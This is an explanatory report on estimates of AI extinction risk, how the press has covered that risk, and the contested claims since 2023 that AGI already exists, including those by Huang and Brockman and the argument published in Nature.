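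The quoted odds can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer at a public event at Harvard University fell between 40% and 60% before the speakers began. The question was adapted from one that AI researchers had answered with a median of 5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, so it was not a representative sample of any wider population.

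In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on the most recent survey, which found that more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This is a view about policy, and a researcher could hold it because of concerns about cyberattacks or job losses rather than extinction.

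### Why forecasters give lower odds

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly political and economic ones within a year or two. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes a four-month tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In the results, published in 2023, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions only the experts' 3%.

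Forecasters with a good record on elections may not be as accurate about a technology that has never existed. The tournament's superforecasters also underestimated how fast AI would advance. Their median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk somewhat, though people who underestimate the speed of AI progress can still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

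The institute asked a newer panel about AI in May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which is far short of extinction, and gave the panel two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

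| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same experts gave estimates from 0.08% to 10%, depending on the date and the condition. Even the 10% estimate is much milder than Hubinger's because it covers 74 years instead of ten and includes disasters that most people would survive.

The superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts, so they were not simply more optimistic. In the earlier tournament, they doubted that a disaster would lead to human extinction.

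### Do such numbers carry any information?

Harford's main objection to these odds is that nobody can check them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, improved forecasting by making people name a measurable event and a deadline, then waiting to see who was right. That can't work for a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to check it.

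Survival would also be weak evidence about whose estimate was better. Suppose one person gives extinction a 10% chance by 2036 and another gives it 0.1%. The first therefore gives survival a 90% chance and the second gives it 99.9%. If humanity is still here in 2036, the odds favouring the first person's estimate over the second's should fall by only about a tenth.

The figures also may not express settled beliefs. A contributor to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the effective altruism forum, argues that most machine-learning researchers have no probability of catastrophe in mind and produce one only to fill in a form. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were far lower after the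 graduates saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their estimates may vary less, but the difference between 5% and 10% is still too small to mean much.

People who defend the numbers can reply that vague words are worse. Coxon and many others say that AI "could" kill everyone, which could mean a chance of one in a million or one in two. Figures at least show that people disagree, and they help people find out why. Joe Carlsmith, for example, gave a separate probability for each premise, so readers could see which one they rejected.

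Decisions also need some estimate, even if nobody states it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. This holds whether the starting probability is 2% or 20%, provided the institute can achieve that reduction, but there is no better evidence for the 0.1 figure than for the others.

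Harford would reply that an accurate number can still be unhelpful. He describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops. Similarly, a government cannot tell from a p(doom) of 10% whether to fear a stolen model, a runaway model or a home-made virus.

On balance, a p(doom) is informative about the person who gives it but adds nothing to the argument for expecting extinction. Listeners who already know Hubinger's reasons should not count his number as another reason.

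Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to test. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock, AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of humanity. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Answers from the experts on the institute's human panel imply roughly a 15% chance of an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031, and about 30% by 2035.

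## How does the press report the risk of extinction?

Extinction is a minor theme in news about AI. In the largest international count, covering January 2022 to October 2024, about one in fourteen of the articles that reported any harm from AI mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Job losses, fake political content, privacy and bias all came up more often. Extinction was more prominent at a few points, especially in spring 2023.

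### How often the danger comes up

The longest record comes from one newspaper, *The New York Times*. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million of the newspaper's articles published since 1986 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. For each paragraph, three paid online workers rated how optimistic it was about AI and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

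Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the final years. The two researchers also trained a program on the workers' labels, ran it on posts from the discussion site Reddit, and found a similar rise there between 2010 and 2015.

The rise started from a very low level. The workers found loss of control in only 231 paragraphs, fewer than 3% of the total. Some of those were probably mistakes, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticked paragraphs didn't express it. With a similar error rate, the true number for loss of control would be about 190. Losing control is also not the same as extinction. One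 of the study's examples is a 2009 report on a meeting, which Horvitz helped to lead, where computer scientists debated whether to limit some research.

Counts made since ChatGPT's release cover many more outlets than earlier ones. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to analyse 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries. The model identified 16,312 articles that reported at least one actual or feared harm, summarised each harm in a sentence and sorted the summaries into categories. One article could count towards several categories.

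| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category covers loss of control and misaligned AI as well as extinction. It accounts for about 1,180 articles, under 3% of those the model processed.

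Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand, and GPT-4o put 15% of them in a clearly wrong category. In six of the twelve broad categories, it caught fewer than 70% of the cases the researchers had found, so the table leaves those six out. But even if it missed 30% of the existential harms, their true share would be only about 10%.

The missing articles are a bigger worry, because the team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles on its final list, mostly due to paywalls and dead links, and had none from Latin America. Newspapers that charge their readers may cover extinction either more or less than free ones do.

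Human coders found something similar in Sweden. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), they sorted articles by whether the core argument concerned a long-term risk, a short-term risk or no risk. In most, the core argument wasn't about risk. After ChatGPT came out, articles about short-term risks increased sharply and those about long-term risks only modestly. One of the long-term articles accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, at least two years before Jacob Coxon accused them of gambling with our lives.

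### Which outlets stress it

Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the European articles that reported a harm and 6.7% of the North American ones, and Africa had the lowest share. Allaham and colleagues found a similar gap between right-leaning outlets (9.1% of articles) and left-leaning ones (6.8%), using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets.

In the study, existential risk appeared in 23.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets in Oceania, and societal harm in 61.5%. These percentages may rest on a handful of articles. The researchers note that such outlets barely feature in the Oceania sample, and three and eight articles out of 13 would give the same percentages.

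*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, compares six countries over the same period using a different set of categories. It groups extinction with ordinary failures and limitations of AI systems. This category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles that reported a harm, but that figure greatly overstates the share about extinction because it also includes complaints about chatbots with weak safeguards.

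Within this category, American outlets seem to divide along political lines. Left-leaning ones wrote about ChatGPT's "crude guardrails", while right-leaning ones wrote about loss of control and "existential catastrophe". The researchers give examples of this contrast but no counts, and only about 460 of their 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets. Those outlets wrote much more about malicious use of AI and discrimination than about this category. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of their articles and discrimination in 36.1%, often as a complaint that chatbots were biased against conservatives.

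### Who gets quoted

*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, looks specifically at how British newspapers covered AI as an existential threat in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Horváthová found 196 relevant articles in 33 newspapers, or about one per newspaper per month, and most mentioned the danger only in passing.

Horváthová then read five of them closely, from the *Daily Mail*, *The Independent*, *The Guardian*, *The Times* and Scotland's *The Herald*. They spent little space on how AI might kill everyone. Typically, an article quoted someone influential on the danger, then moved on to jobs, disinformation or competition with China. Readers who aren't given the reasoning can judge the claim by little more than who made it.

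The five articles mostly named the same few people: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton. Writers tended to call both company heads and academics "experts", and only the *Guardian* columnist really questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. The articles included few opinions from specialists outside computer science, the AI industry and government, and all their sources were men from richer countries. One of the few women mentioned appeared because someone had misused her picture.

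Horváthová studied five articles, chosen for their variety, so the dissertation can't establish what the British press usually does. Horváthová also acknowledges having left-wing politics and starting the project after noticing how much attention the news gave to distant apocalypses. The dissertation also criticises the articles for never mentioning effective altruism, although several people and organisations in them have ties to the movement. It is reasonable to want reporters to disclose such ties, but the dissertation gets some of them wrong. For example, it says that Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Life Institute, when he was an adviser to it.

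An earlier count that Horváthová cites better supports the point about sources. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined British coverage of AI in general during the first eight months of 2018. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government, and 12% of the articles mentioned Musk. Most of the coverage was about products, so reporters were already relying on industry before extinction became a regular subject.

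### What story the article tells

A count of topics does not show what an article argues. Horváthová's 196 articles include some that endorse the extinction claim and some that ridicule it. In October 2024, Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues proposed a way to tell such articles apart in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*. They described four narratives about generative AI, which *New publication* (2024), from the University of Stuttgart's IRIS, summarises:

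- **Existential risk:** future AI could escape human control, perhaps with catastrophic results.
- **Effective accelerationism:** we should develop AI quickly, because its power to solve global problems outweighs the minimal risks.
- **Immediate societal risks:** we should worry about present harms, such as deepfakes and damage to the environment, rather than speculative ones.
- **Balanced risks:** governments should deal with both kinds of danger together.

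A reader can sort articles by whether they take seriously the danger from future AI and the harms AI causes now. An article that stresses only future danger belongs under existential risk, and one that stresses only present harms belongs under immediate risks. An article that stresses both and calls for rules to cover them is balanced. One that plays down both and argues for developing AI quickly is accelerationist.

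Some of Horváthová's five articles are easy to classify. *The Independent*'s report on the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 belongs under existential risk. *The Guardian*'s column belongs under immediate risks because it calls the apocalypse a distraction from problems such as misinformation and inequality. The *Daily Mail* article is harder to classify. It seems balanced because it covers lost jobs and privacy as well as Bostrom's paperclip machine, but it ends by suggesting that people give up developing AI altogether, which the balanced narrative does not recommend.

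The scheme also has no place for articles that make no argument about risk, which were the majority in Sweden. The labels aren't neutral either. IRIS's full name for the third narrative is "real, immediate societal risks", which implies that the risks in the first are not real, and few writers would describe their own view as unbalanced. Gilardi and colleagues meant the scheme as a starting point. According to the Hertie School, where one of them works, they called for independent research into the interests behind each narrative and warned that a dominant one could skew policy and research. None of the counts above uses the four narratives, so we don't know how common each is in the coverage.

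Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, derived their categories from the text instead. They collected 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter users up to April 2023. A program turned each word into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to words used in similar contexts, and then looked for groups of related words. A person labelled each group.

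The method produced dozens of themes, including robot vacuum cleaners, cancer and cryptocurrency. On Twitter, one group contained "take over", "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out", and the researchers labelled it existential risk. The closest newspaper group they list contains "doomsday", "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons", which suggests robot weapons more than superintelligence. They published only a selection of the themes, so the newspapers may also have had a group more like the one on Twitter. The method doesn't show whether a writer who used "wipe out" feared the prospect or was mocking it.

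The team also did 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and concluded that people disagree about three things: how developers should build AI, whether it is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. Extinction is one reason people give for slowing down, but concerns about jobs or bias can also lead someone to want a slowdown. Readers therefore can't tell from a headline about experts who want a slowdown how many of them fear extinction.

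### How a message changes on the way

The pause letter of March 2023 is a good example because its main request was specific. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) reprints the request, and Horváthová's dissertation describes how the *Daily Mail* covered the subject a week later.

| Stage | What it said | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The letter, 22 March 2023 | Laboratories should stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months" | |
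| *Daily Mail* headline, 29 March | "Could AI destroy humanity?" | The request is gone, and destruction is the subject |
| End of the same article | People should abandon the development of AI | A temporary pause has become a permanent stop, and one kind of training has become all AI |
| A passage in Horváthová's dissertation, 2025 | The letter suggested "a pause in AI research" | The six months and the GPT-4 threshold are gone, and "training" has become "research" |

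The headline presented one of the letter's four questions, about minds that might replace us, as the whole story. It had some basis, since the letter did raise that question and the article covered more than the letter. Later versions also left out the threshold, which matters just as much. The letter stated that it was not asking for a general pause in AI development, so a reader who knew only the later versions would think the signatories wanted to stop far more than they did.

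Horváthová criticizes alarmist coverage and had no reason to exaggerate the letter. Another passage in the dissertation gives the six-month length but describes a pause in "the development of AI", and neither passage mentions the GPT-4 threshold. People can drop details just to be brief. One professional interviewed by Anthis and colleagues told relatives "I just sell data", which was easier than explaining AI.

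Sometimes a press release exaggerates a claim before journalists report it. *The Independent*'s headline on the extinction statement, "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn", repeats the exaggeration in the Center for AI Safety's own press release.

### Peaks, averages and autumn 2026

Extinction does not dominate coverage of AI as a whole, though it may have dominated the most prominent moments. The best evidence that it did is Roe and Perkins's count of British headlines from the first five months of 2023, cited by Horváthová. "Impending danger" was the most common theme, with 248 headlines, or 37%.

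That is five times the share in the 27-country study, but the two figures measure different things. Roe and Perkins looked only at headlines, in one country, during the months when alarm was growing fastest. They also counted headlines about danger, not just extinction, so the share about extinction was presumably smaller. The number of articles Horváthová found peaked in May 2023, the month of Hinton's resignation and the one-sentence statement. Horváthová searched only for articles on this theme, so the peak doesn't show whether they crowded out other news about AI.

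These counts also give every article the same weight. *TIME*'s "The End of Humanity" cover would count once, and so would a single sentence near the bottom of a business story. If editors put extinction on covers and front pages, readers could reasonably feel that it is everywhere even if it is a small share of what newspapers print. Nobody has measured how prominently the press displays these stories or how many people read them. The counts exclude television, podcasts and online video, although *AI 2027* probably reached most of its audience through video.

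None of the studies covers autumn 2026. The paper by Anthis and colleagues came out that October but uses newspaper articles only up to June 2024, and the cross-national data end in October 2024. We have view counts for Coxon's thread but no count of the news stories that followed it, so we can't say whether extinction dominated the coverage that September or only the headlines. A useful study would cover news from July 2026 onward, to compare the response to *Pacing the Frontier* with the response to Coxon. It would also check how accurately outlets reported what people said, such as by counting how many, like Axios and The Next Web, gave Evan Hubinger's estimate but left out his remark that the risk from current models was low.

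## Who has said that AGI already exists?

By the time Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026, other people had been announcing the arrival of AGI for nearly three years. They were talking about different systems and meant different things by the term. Most of them defined the term or qualified their claim, but people who repeated the claim often left this out.

### Where the term came from

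Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper that Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on nanotechnology. Hardly anyone noticed the paper. Gubrud used the term for AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and do nearly any job that would otherwise need a human mind.

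Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the term AGI in the early 2000s. He was working with the researcher Ben Goertzel and others on a book about AI that could handle many kinds of problem. Goertzel had considered calling it "real AI" or "strong AI", and Legg suggested AGI instead. In the book, Goertzel defined AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones. His definition doesn't mention the human level.

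A small group on the fringe of AI research took up the term. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". Most researchers were building programs for single tasks, such as Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says those who used the new term were trying to return to the field's original goal of humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative", because it implied that everyone else's work was trivial. She points out that some of that narrower work later helped to advance machine intelligence.

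The definition of AGI then became easier to meet in one respect, because researchers stopped expecting AGI to have a body. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots stayed clumsy, and according to Mitchell, common definitions narrowed first to mental tasks and then to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

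The standard for AGI rose in another respect. DeepMind's founders put AGI on the front page of their first business plan in 2010, and OpenAI's 2018 charter required AI to outperform people rather than match them. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's description of AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Goertzel and his colleagues had always expected machines to pass the human level, which he calls "an arbitrary point", but they treated that as a later stage called superintelligence.

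Definitions of AGI never shifted completely towards "superhuman". Gubrud's original wording already included "surpass", while Legg still defines AGI as an agent that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, which he calls "the natural minimum bar". Someone in 2026 could therefore choose an established definition that the chatbots of 2023 arguably met, or a much stricter one.

### The claims in order

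| When | Who | System | What counted as AGI | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft researchers | GPT-4 | Broad abilities, such as reasoning and planning, at human level or above | An "early (yet still incomplete) version" |
| October 2023 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford | The leading chatbots | Ability to do many tasks without specific training for them | The models had many flaws |
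| December 2024 | Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI employee | o1 | "Better than most humans at most tasks" | Not better than every human at every task |
| April 2025 | Tyler Cowen, an economist | o3 | No definition; he judged by its answers | Simple questions could still trick it |
| February 2026 | Four academics, in *Nature* | Current LLMs | Breadth, with enough depth in each area | AGI need not be perfect or think as people do |
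| March 2026 | Jensen Huang of Nvidia | AI agents | Ability to build a company worth $1 billion | The company need not last |
| 3 September 2026 | Greg Brockman of OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | No definition | A personal view, with users free to judge |
| By 7 September 2026 | Jensen Huang | GPT-6 Astra | No definition | None |

The Microsoft paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, ran to 154 pages, and its title became much better known than its reservations. Critics accused the researchers of exaggerating GPT-4's abilities because Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, launched GPT-4 about a week before the paper came out, he wrote that the model was "still flawed, still limited". Kahn presents this earlier remark as a sign that even Altman distanced himself from the paper.

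Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the claim outright in their title, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They based it on LLMs' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. To predict the next word well, an LLM must learn a great deal about the world as well as grammar. Agüera y Arcas suggested to Musser that language is therefore "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader set of abilities.

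People who lose their language through brain damage can often still do arithmetic or play chess, so in humans these abilities don't depend on language. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs have no clean division between language and reasoning. Because his test is breadth, finding a task that a chatbot does badly doesn't refute him, but a system can also pass his test and still be worse than most people at many things.

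In a 2023 paper, researchers at Google DeepMind also separated the breadth of a system's abilities from their level. They proposed a scale for level, from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". According to Scientific American, they placed ChatGPT and a few other chatbots at "emerging AGI", the level for systems that match or slightly beat an unskilled person at many kinds of mental work. Whether that is a claim that AGI already exists depends on how one reads "emerging". The paper didn't specify which tasks to test or how many a system must manage to count as general.

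The next claims followed OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Kazemi wrote on X that, in his opinion, OpenAI had already achieved AGI and that o1 made this "even more clear". In January 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month.

Cowen wrote of o3 on his blog, Marginal Revolution, "I think it is AGI, seriously." He told readers to ask it lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. This is a fair challenge to people who keep raising their standards, but it relies on readers' impressions instead of a definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces an earlier post on the same blog, which said that the concept of AGI was not especially well defined. The post gave the example of a machine whose intelligence would not be general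 because it can't dribble a basketball "with smarts".

The *Nature* comment, by four authors, argued that the abilities of current LLMs already meet a reasonable standard for general intelligence. It brought a claim previously made in blogs and on social media into a leading scientific journal.

People who say AGI already exists disagree about when it arrived. Some date it to the chatbots of 2023, others to o3 or Astra. They can all be right only if they mean different things by "AGI", and then each claim needs its own evidence. The claims therefore don't show growing agreement that AI has passed a particular threshold.

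### How a podcast answer became a headline

Huang runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In an interview with him released on 22 March 2026, the podcast host Lex Fridman defined AGI as a system that could essentially do Huang's job, that is, start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion. Fridman asked whether such a system might exist within the next five to 20 years.

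"I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." He immediately added a condition: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He was thinking of agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, which might create a digital influencer or a social app that became "an instant success". Many people use such things for a couple of months, he said, and then "it kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 of those agents building Nvidia at "zero percent", TechSpot (2026) reported.

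Huang gave different answers to the two tests in Fridman's definition. He thought an agent might already be able to create something briefly worth $1 billion, but he said that no number of agents could build Nvidia, as he had done. His "yes" therefore applied only to the easier test, and it was a guess about what could happen. Neither Kahn nor TechSpot reports him naming a billion-dollar company that an AI had built.

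Kahn objects that Fridman's definition is narrower than most, because building a business may not require the full range of human mental skills. It is also much more demanding in one way, since hardly anyone has built a company worth $1 billion.

The headline and photo caption leave out most of this context. Kahn's headline quotes "We've achieved AGI" without the "I think", although it adds that nobody can agree on what that means. The caption under Huang's photograph quotes him as saying that "AGI has already been achieved", which is more definite than his actual words. Kahn's article and TechSpot's both include Fridman's definition, Huang's condition and the remark about Nvidia, but people who saw only the quoted sentence could not tell that it was about short-lived companies.

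### What Brockman and Huang said in September

Brockman hedged more at the launch of GPT-6 Astra than his closing line suggests. In a report that Siegler quotes, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to "about this time". According to Information Age, he said only that "it might be about this model" when speaking of Astra itself. He emphasised its ability to operate a user's computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed.

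A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He gave his personal opinion and predicted how others would see the moment, but declined to make an official announcement. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", his only unhedged statement. Siegler guessed that evening that "every headline is going to be that quote".

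Reporters differed over who had made the claim and how firmly. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, said that the company was not officially calling Astra AGI but that Brockman personally thought "we're there". Fried also presented the claim as Brockman's own view and reported that he left users to decide, but the headline attributed the welcome to OpenAI. Franzen wrote that the company itself said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, correctly attributed the claim to Brockman but presented his opinion as a flat statement. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, a test on which Brockman had praised Astra's score, said that it was not claiming the model was AGI.

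"From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years," Huang wrote on X a few days later. "AGI has arrived." The rest of the post congratulated OpenAI and mentioned the Nvidia chips used to train the model, according to Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026). He left out the "I think" from his earlier statement, as well as the billion-dollar company and the condition about how long it had to last.

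Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, could therefore quote Huang in the headline without cutting any of his words. But Huang had not defined AGI, so readers could still misunderstand him. The news agency story in the Times of Oman described AGI as "a hypothetical type of AI" that can match or surpass humans at any intellectual task, and contrasted it with today's systems. Anyone who combined that explanation with the headline would conclude that Huang thought Astra could do any intellectual task. He had not said so, and in March he had accepted a far lower standard.

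Huang also didn't explain what had changed since March. If AGI already existed then, Astra could not have brought it about in September. TechSpot pointed out the repeated claim in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang may have had a stricter definition in mind the second time, but he didn't give one.

Two researchers from the original AGI community were unconvinced. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people do after reading far less than the whole internet. Goertzel had tried Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. That is a strange reason to withhold the term, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can would be at human level by most definitions. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark, which is a better reason.

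### When the word had legal force

Brockman could answer the reporter's question lightly because OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft had changed. For years, a decision that AGI existed would have ended Microsoft's access to technology it had paid for.

When Microsoft first invested $1 billion in 2019, it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology, except AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would reportedly decide when the company had reached AGI. The exclusion was meant to keep such a powerful technology from belonging to one investor. But it also gave the two companies opposing interests in how AGI was defined, because declaring it early would free OpenAI from Microsoft, while declaring it late would protect Microsoft's investment.

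Elon Musk tried to use the vague wording against both companies. In a lawsuit he filed at the end of February 2024, he argued that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. He dropped the suit in June, before a court ruled on the question, and later sued again.

By then OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a definition of AGI that a court could measure. The Information reported in 2024 that their contract from 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion, defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was far from making such profits. Kahn reports that it had $13 billion in revenue in 2025, spent $8 billion more cash than it received, and did not expect to break even until 2030.

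A profit threshold is easier to check than a list of mental abilities, but profits also depend on prices, competition and the cost of running the computers. If several companies built machines that could do everything a person can, competition might keep profits below the threshold, and none of the machines would qualify as AGI. A much less capable product could qualify if its maker had no serious rivals.

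The companies weakened the clause in October 2025, when they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They rewrote their terms again in April 2026. *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026) describes that change as leaving each side much freer to find other partners. By September, as OpenAI's president, Brockman, said, the term "AGI" was no longer a contractual trigger, so he could welcome people to the AGI era without starting a dispute over who owned Astra. This doesn't show that he made the remark because the clause had gone, but the remark carries much less weight than the same words would have in 2023.

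### Altman's "irrelevant marketing term"

Altman told the *Sources* podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", although his company's charter is about AGI. Shortly afterwards, his colleague used the term to launch a product.

Altman had wavered on AGI for some time. In January 2025 he wrote in a blog post that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Around the same time he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". In July 2026, the Chinese journalist 龙 reported in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* that Altman had said on another podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, was near the threshold. AGI is so poorly defined that it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether a model was near it.

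Altman and Brockman disagree less than the two quotations suggest. Both think the term is vague, and Siegler notes that Altman had also said people might later recognise this moment as the arrival of AGI. They differ mainly over whether to keep using the term. Siegler agrees that "AGI" has become a marketing term, but thought Brockman was being "flippant" and might feed the public backlash against AI, because people would take him to mean that the world was about to change overnight.

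### "Super Intelligence" becomes official

The American government soon adopted an even grander term, "Super Intelligence", which the executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use for all AI. According to Arnold & Porter, the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The definition commonly used in federal policy is broad enough to include software that flags doubtful tax returns, because it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people.

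The order changed what officials call a whole class of technology, most of which is nowhere near human level, so it is not a claim that superintelligence exists. The meaning of "AGI" had shifted from a machine with broad abilities towards one that outperforms people, whereas federal officials now use "Super Intelligence" even for ordinary software.

Mitchell had warned two years earlier that different definitions of AGI could change how governments' policies apply. The order avoids that problem for existing rules by keeping the old legal definition, but it makes public debate harder to follow. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders had promised that month to ban superintelligence, and such a ban would also cover federal agencies' spam filters if the word were used as those agencies now have to use it.

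## Is the case for existing AGI sound?

Most people who have said that AGI exists gave an opinion rather than an argument. The fullest argument appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes and called the evidence clear. The four work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, and had spent a year discussing the question.

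### The argument in *Nature*

They start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. People are the clearest example of general intelligence. A pocket calculator lacks it, although it calculates better than any person.
2. Nobody knows everything or can do every mental task, so general intelligence requires neither perfection nor universal mastery.
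3. It doesn't require a humanlike mind either, since the human brain is only one possible design.
4. It does require breadth, meaning ability in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.
5. We never look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer it from what they say and do.
6. If we judge LLMs on the same kind of evidence, they have general intelligence too.

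In the University of California's account of the argument, Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues argue that LLMs have already reached the first two levels and that few people ever reach the third. In March 2025, other researchers at the San Diego campus found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans.

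This is a good argument against holding machines to a higher standard than humans. If general intelligence required making a discovery like Einstein's, almost no human would have it. Chen's summary is that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

The step from the evidence to the conclusion is weaker. We can learn a lot about a person from an exam because human abilities tend to occur together. A student who can solve hard physics problems can almost certainly also remember this morning's conversation and learn the way to a new office, so nobody bothers to test for that. LLMs don't have the usual human combination of abilities, so the same exam result is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine. Asking for more evidence is therefore not a double standard.

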